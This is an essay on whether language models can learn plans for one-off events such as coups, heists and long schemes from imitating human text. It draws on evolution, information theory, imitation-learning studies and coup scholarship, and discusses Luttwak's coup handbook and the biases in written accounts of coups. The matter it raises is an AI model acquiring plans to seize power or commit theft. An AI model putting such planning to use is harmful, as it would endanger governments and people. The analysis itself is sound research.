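# Can language models learn plans for one-off events by imitating human text?

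## Why can blind selection not aim at an event that happens only once?

Natural selection fits living things to their surroundings without a designer. It requires that the members of a population differ, that offspring resemble their parents, and that some variants leave more offspring than others. The more successful variants then become more common over the generations. Trial-and-error learning in a single animal works in a similar way. If a rat presses a lever and food arrives, the rat presses the lever more often afterwards. Engineers who train a computer program by reward likewise strengthen whatever the program did before a good score. These are all forms of *selection on outcomes*, in which behaviour improves because some mechanism keeps the variants whose actual results were good. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, acquire most of their knowledge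 by imitating human writing instead.

Biologists call natural selection blind because new variants arise without regard to what would be useful. A trait then spreads because of the effects it has already had on the ancestors who carried it. A future event has not yet affected anyone, so selection cannot favor a trait for its effects in that event. Selection can respond only after the event has happened, and if the event never recurs, that response comes too late to be useful.

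However, an event that happens only once to an individual can happen many times to its lineage. *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson et al., 2025) gives the example of pine species that keep their seeds in dormant cones until a fire has cleared away the competition. A single tree may experience only one such fire, but its lineage has experienced many. Similarly, each animal dies only once, yet selection has made animals very good at avoiding death. Whether selection can aim at an event therefore depends on the number of attempts made by whatever it works on, which is the lineage in evolution and the individual in trial-and-error learning. A *one-off outcome* is a result that an actor gets only one attempt at, with no earlier attempts of its own to learn from. An officer trying to overthrow a government or a thief trying to rob a particular vault is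 usually in this position.

### Waiting for consequences and imagining them

In *Selection by Consequences* (1981), the psychologist B. F. Skinner described one causal pattern at three levels: the natural selection of species, the strengthening of an individual's behaviour by the events that follow it (operant conditioning), and the survival of cultural practices along with the groups that observe them. Skinner stated a limit that applies at every level: "Only past consequences figure in selection." A species has eyes because some of its ancestors, varying by chance, saw better than others and were more likely to pass the variation on, not in order to see better. Likewise, a habit is formed by the results of past behaviour, not by the results it is about to have, which merely resemble them. Selected behaviour therefore works well only in conditions fairly close to those that selected it.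 Skinner added that people can speed up selection by introducing new variants or rearranging the conditions, but they still have to wait for it to happen.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky drew a contrast between selection and planning that Skinner's scheme leaves little room for. Natural selection behaves somewhat like a planner, he wrote in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), but "only by depending on the actual consequences." An animal that eats sugary food in autumn stores it as fat, lives off the fat through winter, mates in spring, and has young in summer. No animal brain of the time could have traced that chain, but animals with a taste for sugar left more young, so the taste spread. The link between autumn fruit and summer offspring shaped how the brain works, though no brain represented it. This process is slow because every link has to play out in real bodies over many generations.

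A brain that can picture a chain of events can use *foresight*, which means choosing an action by predicting its results before trying it. Chimpanzees have modest foresight. In experiments that Döhl reported in 1970, chimpanzees chose between two keys, each of which opened the first in a series of transparent locked boxes. Each box held the key to the next. One key led through five boxes to food, and the other led to nothing. The chimpanzees learned to work back from the food to the right key. Humans can plan this way over years and across unrelated subjects.

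Skinner held that purpose and reasoning are themselves products of past reinforcement, and that a separate principle of mind explains nothing further. He was partly right, because a planner's knowledge of locks, guards or human loyalty has to come from the past. But the planner may combine that knowledge in a way that has never been rewarded. The timing of the choice matters for a one-off outcome, because selection chooses among variants after their results are in, while a planner using foresight chooses beforehand, wherever the knowledge came from.

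### How much a result can teach

In information theory, a bit is the amount of information that halves the number of possibilities. Suppose a plan has 20 steps with 8 options at each. Picking one of 8 options takes 3 bits, since 8 = 2³, so specifying the whole plan takes 60 bits. The plan is one of 2⁶⁰ possible sequences, or about 1.15 × 10¹⁸.

Now suppose that an attempt can only succeed or fail. If success has probability p, the result carries on average

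H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is never more than 1, and it reaches 1 only when success and failure are equally likely. An actor starting from nothing would therefore need some 60 results, each from an ideally chosen test, to pin the plan down. Blind guessing does far worse than that. If a single sequence works, a failed guess strikes out one possibility and leaves all the others standing, and the average yield per attempt is around 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ bits.

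Real plans are easier to find than this. If a million of the sequences would work, the requirement falls from 60 bits to about 40. Feedback on each step helps much more. A learner who finds out immediately whether each step was right, and can retry it, needs at most 8 tries per step, or 160 in all. Skinner relied on this when he described how a trainer can shape a complex behaviour through a graded series of rewards. Evolutionary theorists similarly explain a complex organ as a sequence of simpler ones, each useful in its time. So complexity alone does not rule out selection, but even with feedback on every step, the learner may need 160 tries. An actor with a single attempt gets its one bit of feedback, or fraction of a bit, only after the attempt is over.

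A population gains more information from each round of selection because many variants are tested at once. If a fraction f of each generation survives to breed, selection supplies about log₂(1/f) bits. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky (2007) gave the example of two parents with 16 children, of whom 2 reproduce. One eighth of the children survive to breed, so selection supplies 3 bits. For mammals, he estimated roughly 1 bit per generation, divided among all the genetic variants under selection in the species. At that rate, a 60-bit plan would take 60 generations even if all selection went toward it, and most selection goes toward removing copying errors.

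This ceiling is too low for species that reproduce sexually. David MacKay argued this in his 2003 textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*. He modelled a genome as G positions, each either good or bad, with fitness equal to the number of good ones. Without sex, a population gains on the order of 1 bit per generation. With sex, parents who carry different good positions have children whose fitness varies by an amount proportional to √G, and keeping the better half raises the average by a similar amount. The gain per generation is then on the order of √G bits, or about 100 for a genome of 10,000 positions.

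Yudkowsky ran into the same effect by accident. He had calculated that selection could maintain no more than 25 megabytes of meaningful human DNA, but his own simulation of a sexual population did not match the theory. When the programmer Wei Dai rewrote the simulation, the amount of information that selection could maintain rose with the inverse square of the mutation rate, and Yudkowsky advised readers not to cite his calculation. Watkins derived an inverse-square law mathematically in *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*. The paper imagines a prisoner who can send messages only by breeding flies, and asks how long a message she can send to a friend outside who catches one released fly and sequences its genome. At a mutation rate of one in a thousand, Watkins's formula allows about 115,000 bits for long genomes under sexual reproduction. If the breeder instead relies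 on short genomes that stay identical throughout the population, the limit is roughly 700 bits.

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) proved the most general result in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*. They showed that the information a population gains in one generation cannot exceed the population size multiplied by a measure of how much fitness varies within it. This limit doubles where selection acts on both parents. For a simple cull, the measure is log₂(1/f), so the older formula gives the amount per parent drawn, which is then multiplied by population size. Populations come near the limit only when selection on each gene is weak. Under very strong selection, the gain drops to as little as one bit per unit of fitness variation, which is why Kimura and Worden earlier derived much stricter limits.

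These corrections are important for biology but matter very little for one-off outcomes. In MacKay's and Watkins's models, each correct position raises fitness on its own, so a genome that is half right is fitter than one that is a quarter right. If a plan works only when all 20 steps are right, selection can't favor a plan with 10 correct steps over one with 5. All of the bounds also count information per generation, and selection gains that information only after the generation has lived or died. Selection therefore has no information about an event that has never occurred, however large the population is.

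### Selecting an ability instead of a plan

Human brains are a product of natural selection, yet humans do things that none of their ancestors did, and often succeed on the first attempt. This is hard to explain if selection cannot prepare anyone for an unprecedented event.

Skinner gave part of the answer in a new preface to *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (chapter 11 of *Recent Issues*). He wrote that natural selection prepares an organism "only for a future that resembles the selecting past", and that the evolution of operant conditioning partly corrected this. An animal that can learn within its lifetime can cope with a food or a danger that its species never met. Selection favoured the ability to form new responses rather than a response to that particular food. It could do so because new foods and dangers kept turning up, even if each one was unique.

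Human reasoning also shows that a brain shaped by selection can do things it was not selected to do. People invented calculus, which none of their early ancestors needed to survive. To explain how, *Homo methodologicus and the origin of science and civilisation* (2023) proposes that early humans reasoned logically to keep lunar calendars and plan for food cycles, and used abstraction to develop stone tools and shelters, and that later people applied these abilities to purposes unrelated to survival. That history is a hypothesis, and others could fit the same facts, but the point depends only on the existence of calculus.

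Kouvaris and colleagues (2017), in *How evolution learns to generalise*, compare evolution to a learning algorithm. An algorithm trained on one set of examples can do well on new ones if it has captured regularities that hold in both. They argue that selection, though it lacks foresight, can similarly produce new forms that fit an environment not yet encountered if that environment shares structure with earlier ones. They stress that such generalisation is never guaranteed and depends on specific conditions.

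Mass extinctions had too little in common with ordinary times for the usual advantages to reliably predict which genera survived. *How predictable are mass extinction events?* (2023) reports that for most of the fossil record, the best predictors of whether a genus survived were how widely it ranged and how many species it contained. During mass extinctions and their aftermaths, different traits were associated with survival.

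Selection for a general ability also does not settle what the ability will be used for, so a creature capable of a plan may not be inclined to act on it. Yudkowsky observes that when human ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get the things their brains already found rewarding, such as calories and sex. They did not plan to have as many descendants as possible, an idea that no one had yet formulated. So people invented condoms for their own ends, although natural selection would hardly have favoured using them as a specific behaviour.

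### Spreading the risk

Lehman and colleagues offer a different challenge that does not depend on brains. They write about Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risks to which people can attach a probability from uncertainty that no one can measure. They agree that evolution has no foresight, but its products often cope well with shocks that nothing could have anticipated. For example, zebra mussels from Europe reached the North American Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks in the late 1980s. Although they were far outside the setting in which they had evolved, the mussels spread quickly, displaced native species and clogged water intake pipes.

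Lehman and colleagues explain this by a process they call diversify-and-filter. Living things keep branching into new ways of life, each in effect a bet about the future, and these create new and unforeseeable conditions for one another. Those that fail die out, no matter how late the failure comes, and almost any part of an organism, including how it learns, can change in response. What remains after hundreds of millions of years tends to be robust. Lehman and colleagues contrast this with the usual practice in machine learning, where developers collect the situations they can think of, train a single system on them and hope it will cope with the rest.

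The argument is persuasive about survival, but it does not show that selection can aim at a one-off event. Lake Erie was new to the mussels, but it was still a lake, so their success looks more like a broad ability carrying over than like preparation for Lake Erie. A population can also hedge through variety. If enough variants exist, one of them may happen to suit whatever comes, but nobody can identify it beforehand, and the others fare worse. Trilobites flourished for more than 200 million years before better-adapted predators helped to drive them extinct. Surviving a shock is also easier than carrying out a specific plan, because many different responses will do. To cover a 60-bit plan by variety alone, a population would need about 10¹⁸ members, each trying a different sequence, while an officer with one chance at a coup can try only one.

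Blind selection therefore can't directly select a specific plan for an event that happens only once, but it can select general abilities such as foresight, which can produce such a plan.

Language models are a harder case because they are trained on the products of human foresight. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, it predicts each next *token*, a word or part of a word, in existing text. After each batch of text, the training procedure calculates how a small change to each parameter would have affected the predictions, and adjusts all the parameters accordingly. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025), an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, estimates that a thousand such batches can teach a network far more than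 a thousand generations of selection can add to a genome. Developers then train the model further, often with rewards. Pretraining is blind, as natural selection is, but it is guided by success at predicting text, a task repeated trillions of times. The text includes accounts of coups, heists and long schemes, written by or about people who thought ahead, and the model learns from them without being scored on whether a coup succeeded. Lehman and colleagues leave open how far the human reasoning in such text can make up for what a training method lacks. Imitating such text may let a model produce plans for one-off outcomes despite the limit on blind selection, or it may yield only descriptions of plans that the model could not carry out, adapt to a new situation or be moved to act on.

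## How does a language model learn plans that it was never rewarded for carrying out?

During pretraining, a language model takes in a stretch of human writing and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then checks how much probability the model gave to the token that the writer actually used. The error on that token, called the loss, is

loss = −log₂ p(token | context)

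where the context is the text that comes before the token. With a logarithm to base 2, the loss comes out in bits. A token with probability 1 costs nothing, and the cost rises as the probability falls.

Suppose a fictional heist story contains the line "Ines had watched the museum for a month, and she knew that the guards changed at midnight." At first the model gives "midnight" a probability of 0.05, so the loss on that word is −log₂ 0.05, or about 4.3 bits. Training adjusts the parameters to make "midnight" slightly more likely in this context. After many more adjustments, some of them from other stories about guards and night shifts, the probability reaches 0.5 and the loss falls to 1 bit. The model has become better at continuing heist stories without carrying out a theft, and the loss would have fallen just as far if Ines had been arrested in the next chapter.

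A written plan provides much more information than an attempt because losses add up over a passage. One attempt at the 20-step plan in the earlier example yields at most 1 bit, but a written account lists all 20 steps. A model with no information about the plan gives each correct step a probability of 1/8, so its loss is 3 bits per step, or 60 bits in total. Training on the account once rarely stores all of it in the model's parameters, but the text contains all the information needed to do so. That information is about which plan the writer described, and the loss does not measure whether the plan would work.

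Engineers call this kind of training *imitation learning*. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey of the field, defines it as learning to act by observing and imitating proficient agents, and notes that the learner is not generally meant to outperform them. In the simplest version, behavioural cloning, training raises the probability of whatever the demonstrator did in each situation. Pretraining does the same, with the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action. To write, the model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats.

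When a model learns from a journalist's account of a bank robbery, the demonstrator is the journalist, not the robbers. The journalist demonstrates how to write about a robbery, and the model learns only what the journalist put into words about the robbers' actions. But a plan can consist entirely of words, so a model that writes what a good planner would write has produced a plan, even though it has learned nothing directly about drilling or driving.

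### From observation to behaviour

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes writes in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that pretraining "magically transmutes observations into behavior". If the next letter in the training text is "a", the model becomes more likely to output "a" in that context. He contrasts this with how people learn from one another. A person who watches someone else learns to predict sights and sounds, but acting means sending commands to one's own arms and mouth, and there is no straightforward way to translate those predictions into commands.

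People often imitate each other, but Byrnes argues that they do so because they want to, whether or not they are aware of it. Someone is more likely to take up skateboarding if a person they admire does it, and less likely if a person they despise does. In another of his examples, a man called Ahmed queues for a few minutes and comes away with ice cream. An observer with no social instincts would learn what Ahmed wanted and what queueing leads to, but would join the queue only if they already wanted ice cream. A pretrained model needs no such desire, because training on text has already given it a tendency to produce similar text.

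Most people who read a heist novel learn something about how a burglary might go but never write or attempt one. A base model trained on the same novel will continue a burglary scene if given the opening lines. It has no separate step between knowing how such a plan goes and being able to write one. Writing about a burglary is different from carrying one out, so this does not settle whether models act on the schemes in their training text.

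Byrnes adds two cautions about describing language models as imitators of people. A model has to generalise to contexts unlike its training text, and it may do so in ways no human would. The training text also differs systematically from human behaviour, since much of it is fiction or raw data. The second caution is especially important for plans, because a burglary in a story can succeed when the plot requires it, even if the plan would fail in reality.

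### Who paid for the plan?

Pretraining never tests the plans a model learns, so any merit in them has to come from the people who made them or wrote about them. Some of those people had foresight. Others followed practices that their societies had kept because they worked, sometimes without anyone knowing why.

The psychologist Donald Campbell tried to explain both kinds of knowledge by a single process, which he called blind variation and selective retention. Something makes trials without knowing in advance which will succeed, and the successful ones survive. Gary Cziko's book *Without Miracles* quotes Campbell's claim that this process is fundamental to "all genuine increases in knowledge". A competent planner does not try things at random, and Campbell explained this using what Principia Cybernetica Web, an online encyclopedia of systems theory, calls a vicarious selector. This is knowledge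 kept from earlier trials that lets the planner reject a bad option without trying it. For example, a burglar who remembers that dogs bark can rule out a route that passes a dog. *The Principle of Blind Variation*, a web page that follows Campbell, traces a person's expectations about what will work back to earlier trial and error.

*Vicarious selection* also covers learning from other people's attempts. For example, reading about a failed burglary can be enough to deter someone from trying the same route.

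Campbell's theory is difficult to refute, and Cziko concedes that some ways of stating it make it true by definition. Christensen and Hooker (1999), in *The Organization of Knowledge*, object that Campbell did not explain what qualifies one process to stand in for another. This objection applies with some force to written plans. The burglar's memory can stand in for real dogs because it comes from experience with them, but a novelist's sentence about dogs may be based on experience, taken from other novels or made up. Text can pass on the benefit of earlier trials only to the extent that real results influenced what people wrote.

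Imitation can be very effective when the people being imitated already know what works. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) compares two Arctic expeditions. In 1846 ice trapped Sir John Franklin's ships at King William Island in northern Canada. His crew had a large library and food for three years, but they did not know how to live off the land, and all of them died. The Netsilik Inuit had lived there for almost a thousand years. When Roald Amundsen wintered on the island in 1903 and 1904, he learned from them how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds. His crew survived and completed the first traverse of the Northwest Passage.

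Amundsen made the traverse only once, but he prepared for it partly with skills that other people had refined over generations. The Netsilik had managed to stay alive in the cold many times, though they had not rehearsed the voyage. Demonstrators do not need to understand what they pass on. Boyd and colleagues also describe Fijian food taboos that discourage pregnant women from eating fish that contain dangerous toxins. The women share the taboos but give quite different explanations for them.

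### Rogers's model of imitation

In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (1988), the anthropologist Alan Rogers showed that imitation need not benefit a population, even though it seems to save the imitator effort. He imagined an animal called a snerdwump, which lives in an environment with two possible states, each calling for a different behaviour. The right behaviour adds an amount b to a baseline fitness w, and the wrong one subtracts b. Some snerdwumps find out the state for themselves, which reduces the benefit by a fraction c, so their fitness is w + b(1 − c). Others copy a random member of the previous generation, which does not itself reduce their fitness.

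In each generation there is a probability u that something disturbs the environment, after which either state is equally likely. A copied behaviour may have passed through several imitators, but the chain always leads back to an animal that paid to find out. If that happened τ generations ago, the chance that nothing has disturbed the environment since is (1 − u)^τ. When a fraction p of the population imitates, adding up all the possible chains gives an imitator a fitness of

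w + b(1 − p)(1 − u) / (1 − p(1 − u)).

Rogers drew his graph with w = b = 1, c = 0.9 and u = 0.8. An individual learner then has a fitness of 1.1. The first imitator has a fitness of 1.2, because nearly everyone it might copy has recently checked the environment. If everyone imitated, nobody would check the environment, and fitness would fall to 1.0, the same as guessing. Natural selection therefore increases the share of imitators until they do no better than individual learners, which happens here when five ninths of the population imitate. Everyone then has a fitness of 1.1, the same as in a population without imitators.

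Boyd and colleagues accept this result and describe such imitators as free riders. They argue that culture can still raise average fitness if it helps a population produce useful information as well as share it. Individuals can learn for themselves when the evidence is clear and imitate when it is not. Improvements can also accumulate, since each generation starts from the previous generation's best design instead of from nothing. Learners can also copy several successful people and combine what they take from each. An Inuit hunter might copy one man's bow and another's way of plaiting the sinew that reinforces it, and end up with a better bow than either. In each case someone still has to make the original trials, but the population benefits more from each trial.

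*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) extends the model to include an AI system. It treats language models as having learned socially from people, since their training text covers much of what people have written online. The simulation had 1,000 agents in a world with a 1% chance of changing at each step. Agents could learn for themselves with a penalty, or copy either another agent or the AI without one. The AI matched the population average after every step. Average fitness settled at about 0.58, the same as with individual learning alone.

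Collins and colleagues stress how simple their simulation is, and Rogers's paradox does not apply directly to a model trained once on existing books. The paradox arises because imitators displace the individuals who do the learning, and a new model cannot displace authors who have already finished writing. However, the model still depends on what other people learned, and what it copies goes out of date. For example, if a building's security arrangements have a 10% chance of changing each year, a 20-year-old description has only a 12% chance of still being right (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12).

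The remedies that Boyd and colleagues describe are also only partly available to a language model. It can combine material from millions of writers, but the training loss does not give more weight to successful planners than to failed ones. Successful planners have more influence only if people write more about them or developers choose training text to give them more influence.

Imitation therefore still depends on selection, but the failures happen to other people, such as the earlier people who developed a traditional practice. Nobody may ever have tested a plan for a one-off event, so its merit depends on the planner's foresight as well as on earlier trials. A model that copies the finished plan gets the result of that foresight for one situation. It would gain much more by learning how the planner arrived at the plan.

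### Learning how to find things out

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested whether a system could learn to experiment purely by imitation. They compared this to becoming a scientist by reading a textbook about past experiments. Their artificial world had five variables, A to E, some of which influenced others, and the pattern of influences changed in every episode. An expert program first changed each variable in turn and recorded the effects. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and used its findings to choose the best action. A neural network learned to predict the expert's actions but took none of its own during training.

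Lampinen and colleagues excluded from the training data every case in which D influenced E, even indirectly. They then tested the network in worlds where E depended mainly on D, or on other variables acting through D. The network had to discover D's influence through its own experiments and then use it. It earned close to the maximum reward, and its choices matched the expert strategy significantly better than they matched any of four simpler rules. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered. The network learned to experiment on exactly those five, even in combinations it had never seen the expert investigate.

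Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model with no training beyond pretraining. In a text puzzle, the model had to work out whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. It could change one object and see the result before making its final choice. The prompt included four worked examples covering only two of the three features, and the test used the third. Chinchilla generalised correctly only when the examples included explanations or written reasoning. The researchers had also selected examples that worked well on the two familiar features, so the result depended on a carefully designed prompt.

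The networks in these experiments could run several trials before pursuing the goal. When Lampinen and colleagues let a network only observe at test time, this was not enough. Someone planning a coup cannot rehearse the whole coup, but they can find out whether a particular officer is willing to talk. Learning how to experiment can therefore help with a one-off outcome if the planner can test parts of the plan separately.

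*Thought Cloning* (Hu and Clune, 2023) studied whether a system benefits from imitating a demonstrator's reasoning as well as its actions. Hu and Clune used BabyAI, a simulated grid of nine rooms containing keys, balls, boxes and locked doors. An agent receives a written task, such as putting a key next to the blue ball and then picking up the green key. It sees only a small area in front of it, and some tasks take hundreds of steps. A hand-coded program can solve every task, and Hu and Clune translated its internal state into short sentences such as "open red door to explore". This gave them a million demonstrations in which a thought accompanied each action. The training loss had one −log p term for the thoughts and another for the actions, both in the same form as the pretraining loss.

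Agents that imitated both thoughts and actions learned faster and reached a higher final success rate than agents that imitated actions alone. Over five training runs, the difference was statistically significant at all four points Hu and Clune tested (p between 0.008 and 0.021). A network of nearly the same design did worse when it wasn't trained to imitate thoughts, and so did an action-only agent with twice as many demonstrations. The advantage also grew as tasks became harder than those in training. When Hu and Clune gave the agent correct thoughts from the solver, it completed almost every task, so most of its failures without them came from choosing the wrong plan.

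The thoughts in this experiment came from a program that always had a correct plan. People thinking aloud are less reliable, and Hu and Clune imitated this only by adding some random noise. During training, an early version of the agent always acted on correct thoughts from the data, so it never had to recover from its own mistakes. In tests, it would repeat a wrong thought until it ran out of time. Hu and Clune solved this by gradually replacing the supplied thoughts with the agent's own. Pretraining has a similar weakness because the context always consists of existing text, never the model's own output, though human writing does contain many examples of people noticing and correcting their mistakes.

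Developers have since made written reasoning standard in leading language models, largely by rewarding correct answers. These models are therefore no longer evidence of what imitation can do by itself. A clearer case came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek trained several smaller models to imitate about 800,000 samples of text, most of them reasoning produced with its R1 model. The smaller models became much better at mathematics without any rewards during this training. However, R1 had learned through rewards, so here too the selection had happened before the imitation began.

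### When a model's own choices mislead it

A model that predicts an expert well can still make mistakes once it starts acting on its own. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. It correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. When the model chooses for itself, it picks a box at random and predicts with certainty that the prize will be inside, although the real chance is one half.

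The expert's choice was evidence about the prize because the expert knew where it was. The model's choice is not, but the model treats it in the same way. If θ is the hidden fact, a the action and o what follows, a predictor calculates

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a).

When the model has chosen the action itself without knowing θ, the correct calculation leaves out P(a | θ).

This mistake can make a model more confident in a choice that has just failed. Ortega and colleagues describe five slot machines, of which the best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert chooses the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose a model imitating the expert chooses machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss should cut the odds that machine 3 is the best to a third (0.25/0.75). But the model also counts its own choice as if the expert had made it, which multiplies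 the odds by six (0.6/0.1), so the odds double overall. In two of the three sample runs they print, the model settled on the wrong machine. With the corrected calculation, it was mostly choosing the best machine by the end of all three.

A language model's actions and observations are both tokens, so the same confusion can occur. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) gives the example of a trader who makes money using private information. A model that imitates the trader's purchases but lacks that information would predict a profit whatever it bought.

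Ortega and colleagues also note that the problem does not arise if the record contains everything that guided the expert's choices, and that it has little effect if later observations reveal the hidden fact clearly enough. Training can also correct it if an expert is available to say, after each choice the model makes, what they would have done at that point. Stored demonstrations cannot provide this correction, however many are collected. Ortega and colleagues left open how to learn from such records when the expert's reasons are missing.

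The results of Lampinen and colleagues fit these conditions. Their expert knew nothing in advance about how the five variables were connected, and the network could see everything the expert found out. Lampinen and colleagues also trained networks on data in which the rewarded object always stood out in colour, shape and texture at once, so the rewards alone could not show which feature mattered. Networks that also learned to predict explanations later chose objects by the feature the explanations named. The researchers still expect systems that receive feedback on their own actions to learn more robust strategies than systems trained only by imitation.

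Written plans often include the planner's reasons, which gives language models an advantage over systems trained only on actions. If a memoirist explains that a coup leader moved early because the palace guard had already agreed to stand aside, a model can learn to connect the move with the agreement. If the memoirist keeps the agreement secret, the text shows only that the leader moved early and succeeded, and a model that proposes the same move elsewhere may predict success even where the guards have made no such agreement.

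## What do written accounts of coups, heists and long schemes leave out?

A memoirist may conceal an agreement with the palace guard, but a language model is trained on accounts of many coups, and another writer may have described a similar agreement. What the model can learn therefore depends on what all these writers chose to include and how much of the plotters' skill anyone could have put into words.

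### One attempt for the plotter, hundreds in the record

People who attempt a coup rarely get a second chance, but there have been hundreds of attempts. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, counted 457 in 94 countries. They define an attempt as an illegal, open move by soldiers or other members of the state's elite to remove the chief executive. An attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, a threshold which Powell and Thyne admit is somewhat arbitrary. The 1991 plot against Mikhail Gorbachev failed by this rule because it removed him for only three days. In total, 227 of the attempts (49.7%) succeeded.

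That share has hardly changed since. VOA's *By The Numbers*, which uses Powell and Thyne's later data, lists 492 attempts up to October 2023, of which 245 succeeded. Eight of the attempts were in Niger, and five of those succeeded. On 29 August 2026, soldiers there fought for several hours against the military government that had taken power in 2023, and lost, according to The Conversation's *Niger's failed coup is a warning to the Sahel's military rulers* (2026). Powell and Thyne added the attempt to their list the same day.

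When about half of all attempts succeed, each result provides almost 1 bit of information. A first-time plotter has none of this information from experience, while a reader of the record could in principle draw on 457 bits. That is an upper limit, because results add up only if the cases resemble one another. A list of outcomes also teaches little without an account of what each group of plotters did.

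Two well-known books try to draw general lessons from coups. Luttwak (2016), in *Coup d'État*, first published in 1968, compares his handbook to a cookery book for enthusiastic amateurs who have the right ingredients. These include a poor economy, a centralised government, little foreign control and a political life confined to a few people. According to Kirkus Reviews' *Coup d'Etat*, he drew on more than 300 attempts in 70 countries. The political scientist Naunihal Singh later assembled 471 attempts from 1950 to 2000 and spent 300 hours interviewing participants. His *Seizing power* treats a coup as a coordination game, which Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains as a situation in which each person wants to do whatever the others are doing. An officer who dislikes the plotters may still join them if he expects everyone else to, and popular plotters may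 lose if officers expect them to lose.

In *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, the historian Danny Orbach (2017) contrasts the two books. He describes Luttwak's coup as a kind of battle, which the faster and more skilful side wins. Singh objects that both sides want to rule the country, not destroy it, so they limit their use of weapons and give up once they appear to be losing. Orbach overstates the contrast, since Luttwak himself writes that coups rarely succeed if the plotters use their guns much. Still, Luttwak and Singh both studied largely the same record with care and reached different explanations of what decides a coup, and a language model has no obvious way to do better.

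General lessons drawn from past coups can also fail in the next one. Orbach points out that Singh's sample starts in 1950 and that seven of his eight detailed case studies come from Ghana. Singh concluded that ideology matters little, but in Japan in February 1936, a coup that some senior officers supported collapsed after the emperor, whom the rebels regarded as divine, ordered the army to put it down. Singh also stressed the value of announcing victory on national television. Turkish plotters did this in 2016 and still lost, because the president reached the public through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks.

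At least one plotter seems to have used Luttwak's handbook. In August 1972 fighter jets attacked the airliner carrying King Hassan II of Morocco, reportedly on the orders of his defence minister, Mohammad Oufkir. The king survived, and Oufkir was dead by the end of the day. Searchers found a heavily annotated copy of the book on Oufkir's desk. One failure is weak evidence about the quality of the advice, and Luttwak denies that he meant to write a practical manual. Security officials from more than one country also told him that the book had helped inspire their precautions against coups, such as keeping several rival armed forces so that none has a monopoly. All copied information goes out of date, and published plans can do so faster because their potential targets read them too.

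### Hindsight and secrecy

On the afternoon of 20 July 1944, German officers had to decide whether to join the plot against Hitler without knowing whether he was alive. Orbach writes that the plotters' assurances that the whole army supported them influenced many of these officers at first. Later writers know that Hitler survived, and they tend to choose details that seem to explain the ending, so the warning signs look clearer than they did at the time. A model trained on such histories learns which details accompany a known outcome, but a planner has to judge how likely each outcome is from what is visible beforehand. A model that bases this judgment on those associations will tend to be overconfident.

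Accounts written afterwards also leave out backup plans that weren't needed. If a gang prepared three ways out of a building and used the first, a newspaper will probably describe only that one. A language model trained on many such reports may learn to write plans as a single sequence of steps, with no alternative if a step fails.

Written accounts also omit what plotters kept secret. Luttwak points out that a sudden coup requires earlier agreements about who will do what and who will get what afterwards. Plotters have good reason to hide those conversations, and many never write them down. Their public statements are a poor substitute because, as Powell and Thyne observe, coup leaders almost always say they acted for democracy and freedom. Most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took. They thought about their own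 interests and their responsibility for their soldiers, and chose the side that seemed more likely to win. The officers were recalling events long past, so hindsight may have distorted their accounts too. But a model that had only the public statements would overrate ideals and underrate private bargains.

Secrecy also affects which thefts writers can describe. A thief who never gets caught leaves no confession or trial transcript. Detailed accounts of real thefts therefore come disproportionately from people who got caught, and a model that imitates these accounts may pick up the habits that gave them away.

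Governments also invent or exaggerate plots to justify repression. Powell and Thyne leave out plots and rumours for this reason, and because news organisations often do not report them. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* includes plots, listing 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. Counting the conspiracies lowers the success rate from 54% to 41%. Someone deciding whether to begin a plot would also want to count the groups that gave up before anyone noticed them, but nobody knows how many there were.

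### Drama and fiction

Newspapers and historians write more about exciting events than dull ones. If they favored successes equally for every kind of plan, a model would overestimate the chances of all plans equally but could still learn which kind works best. A model is misled more when coverage depends on both the method and the result. Suppose 50 groups try a bold plan and 50 try a dull one. Writers cover every bold success but only a third of the bold failures. They cover a third of the dull successes and half of the dull failures.

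| Plan | Real attempts | Real successes | Attempts in print | Successes in print |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 50 | 20 (40%) | 30 | 20 (67%) |
| Dull | 50 | 30 (60%) | 20 | 10 (50%) |

Dull plans work more often than bold ones, but a model that learned from published cases would prefer the bold ones. Accounts of spectacular failures can also mislead the model about which problems to prepare for. A plot that ends in a gun battle gets a book, while one that fails because a colonel did not return a call may get a sentence, so a model that imitates these accounts will prepare for gun battles and neglect mundane problems like the unreturned call.

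These figures are invented, and the size of the real effect is unknown. Powell and Thyne did test for two related biases, checking whether the events in earlier datasets for which they could find no evidence clustered in particular regions or years. Neither pattern was statistically significant. They did not test for drama, but they found that raw accounts can be very unreliable. Of the 1,259 alleged coups they investigated individually, they could find no evidence for 171, and another 167 involved no open attempt to seize power. Several of the earlier datasets recorded only successes.

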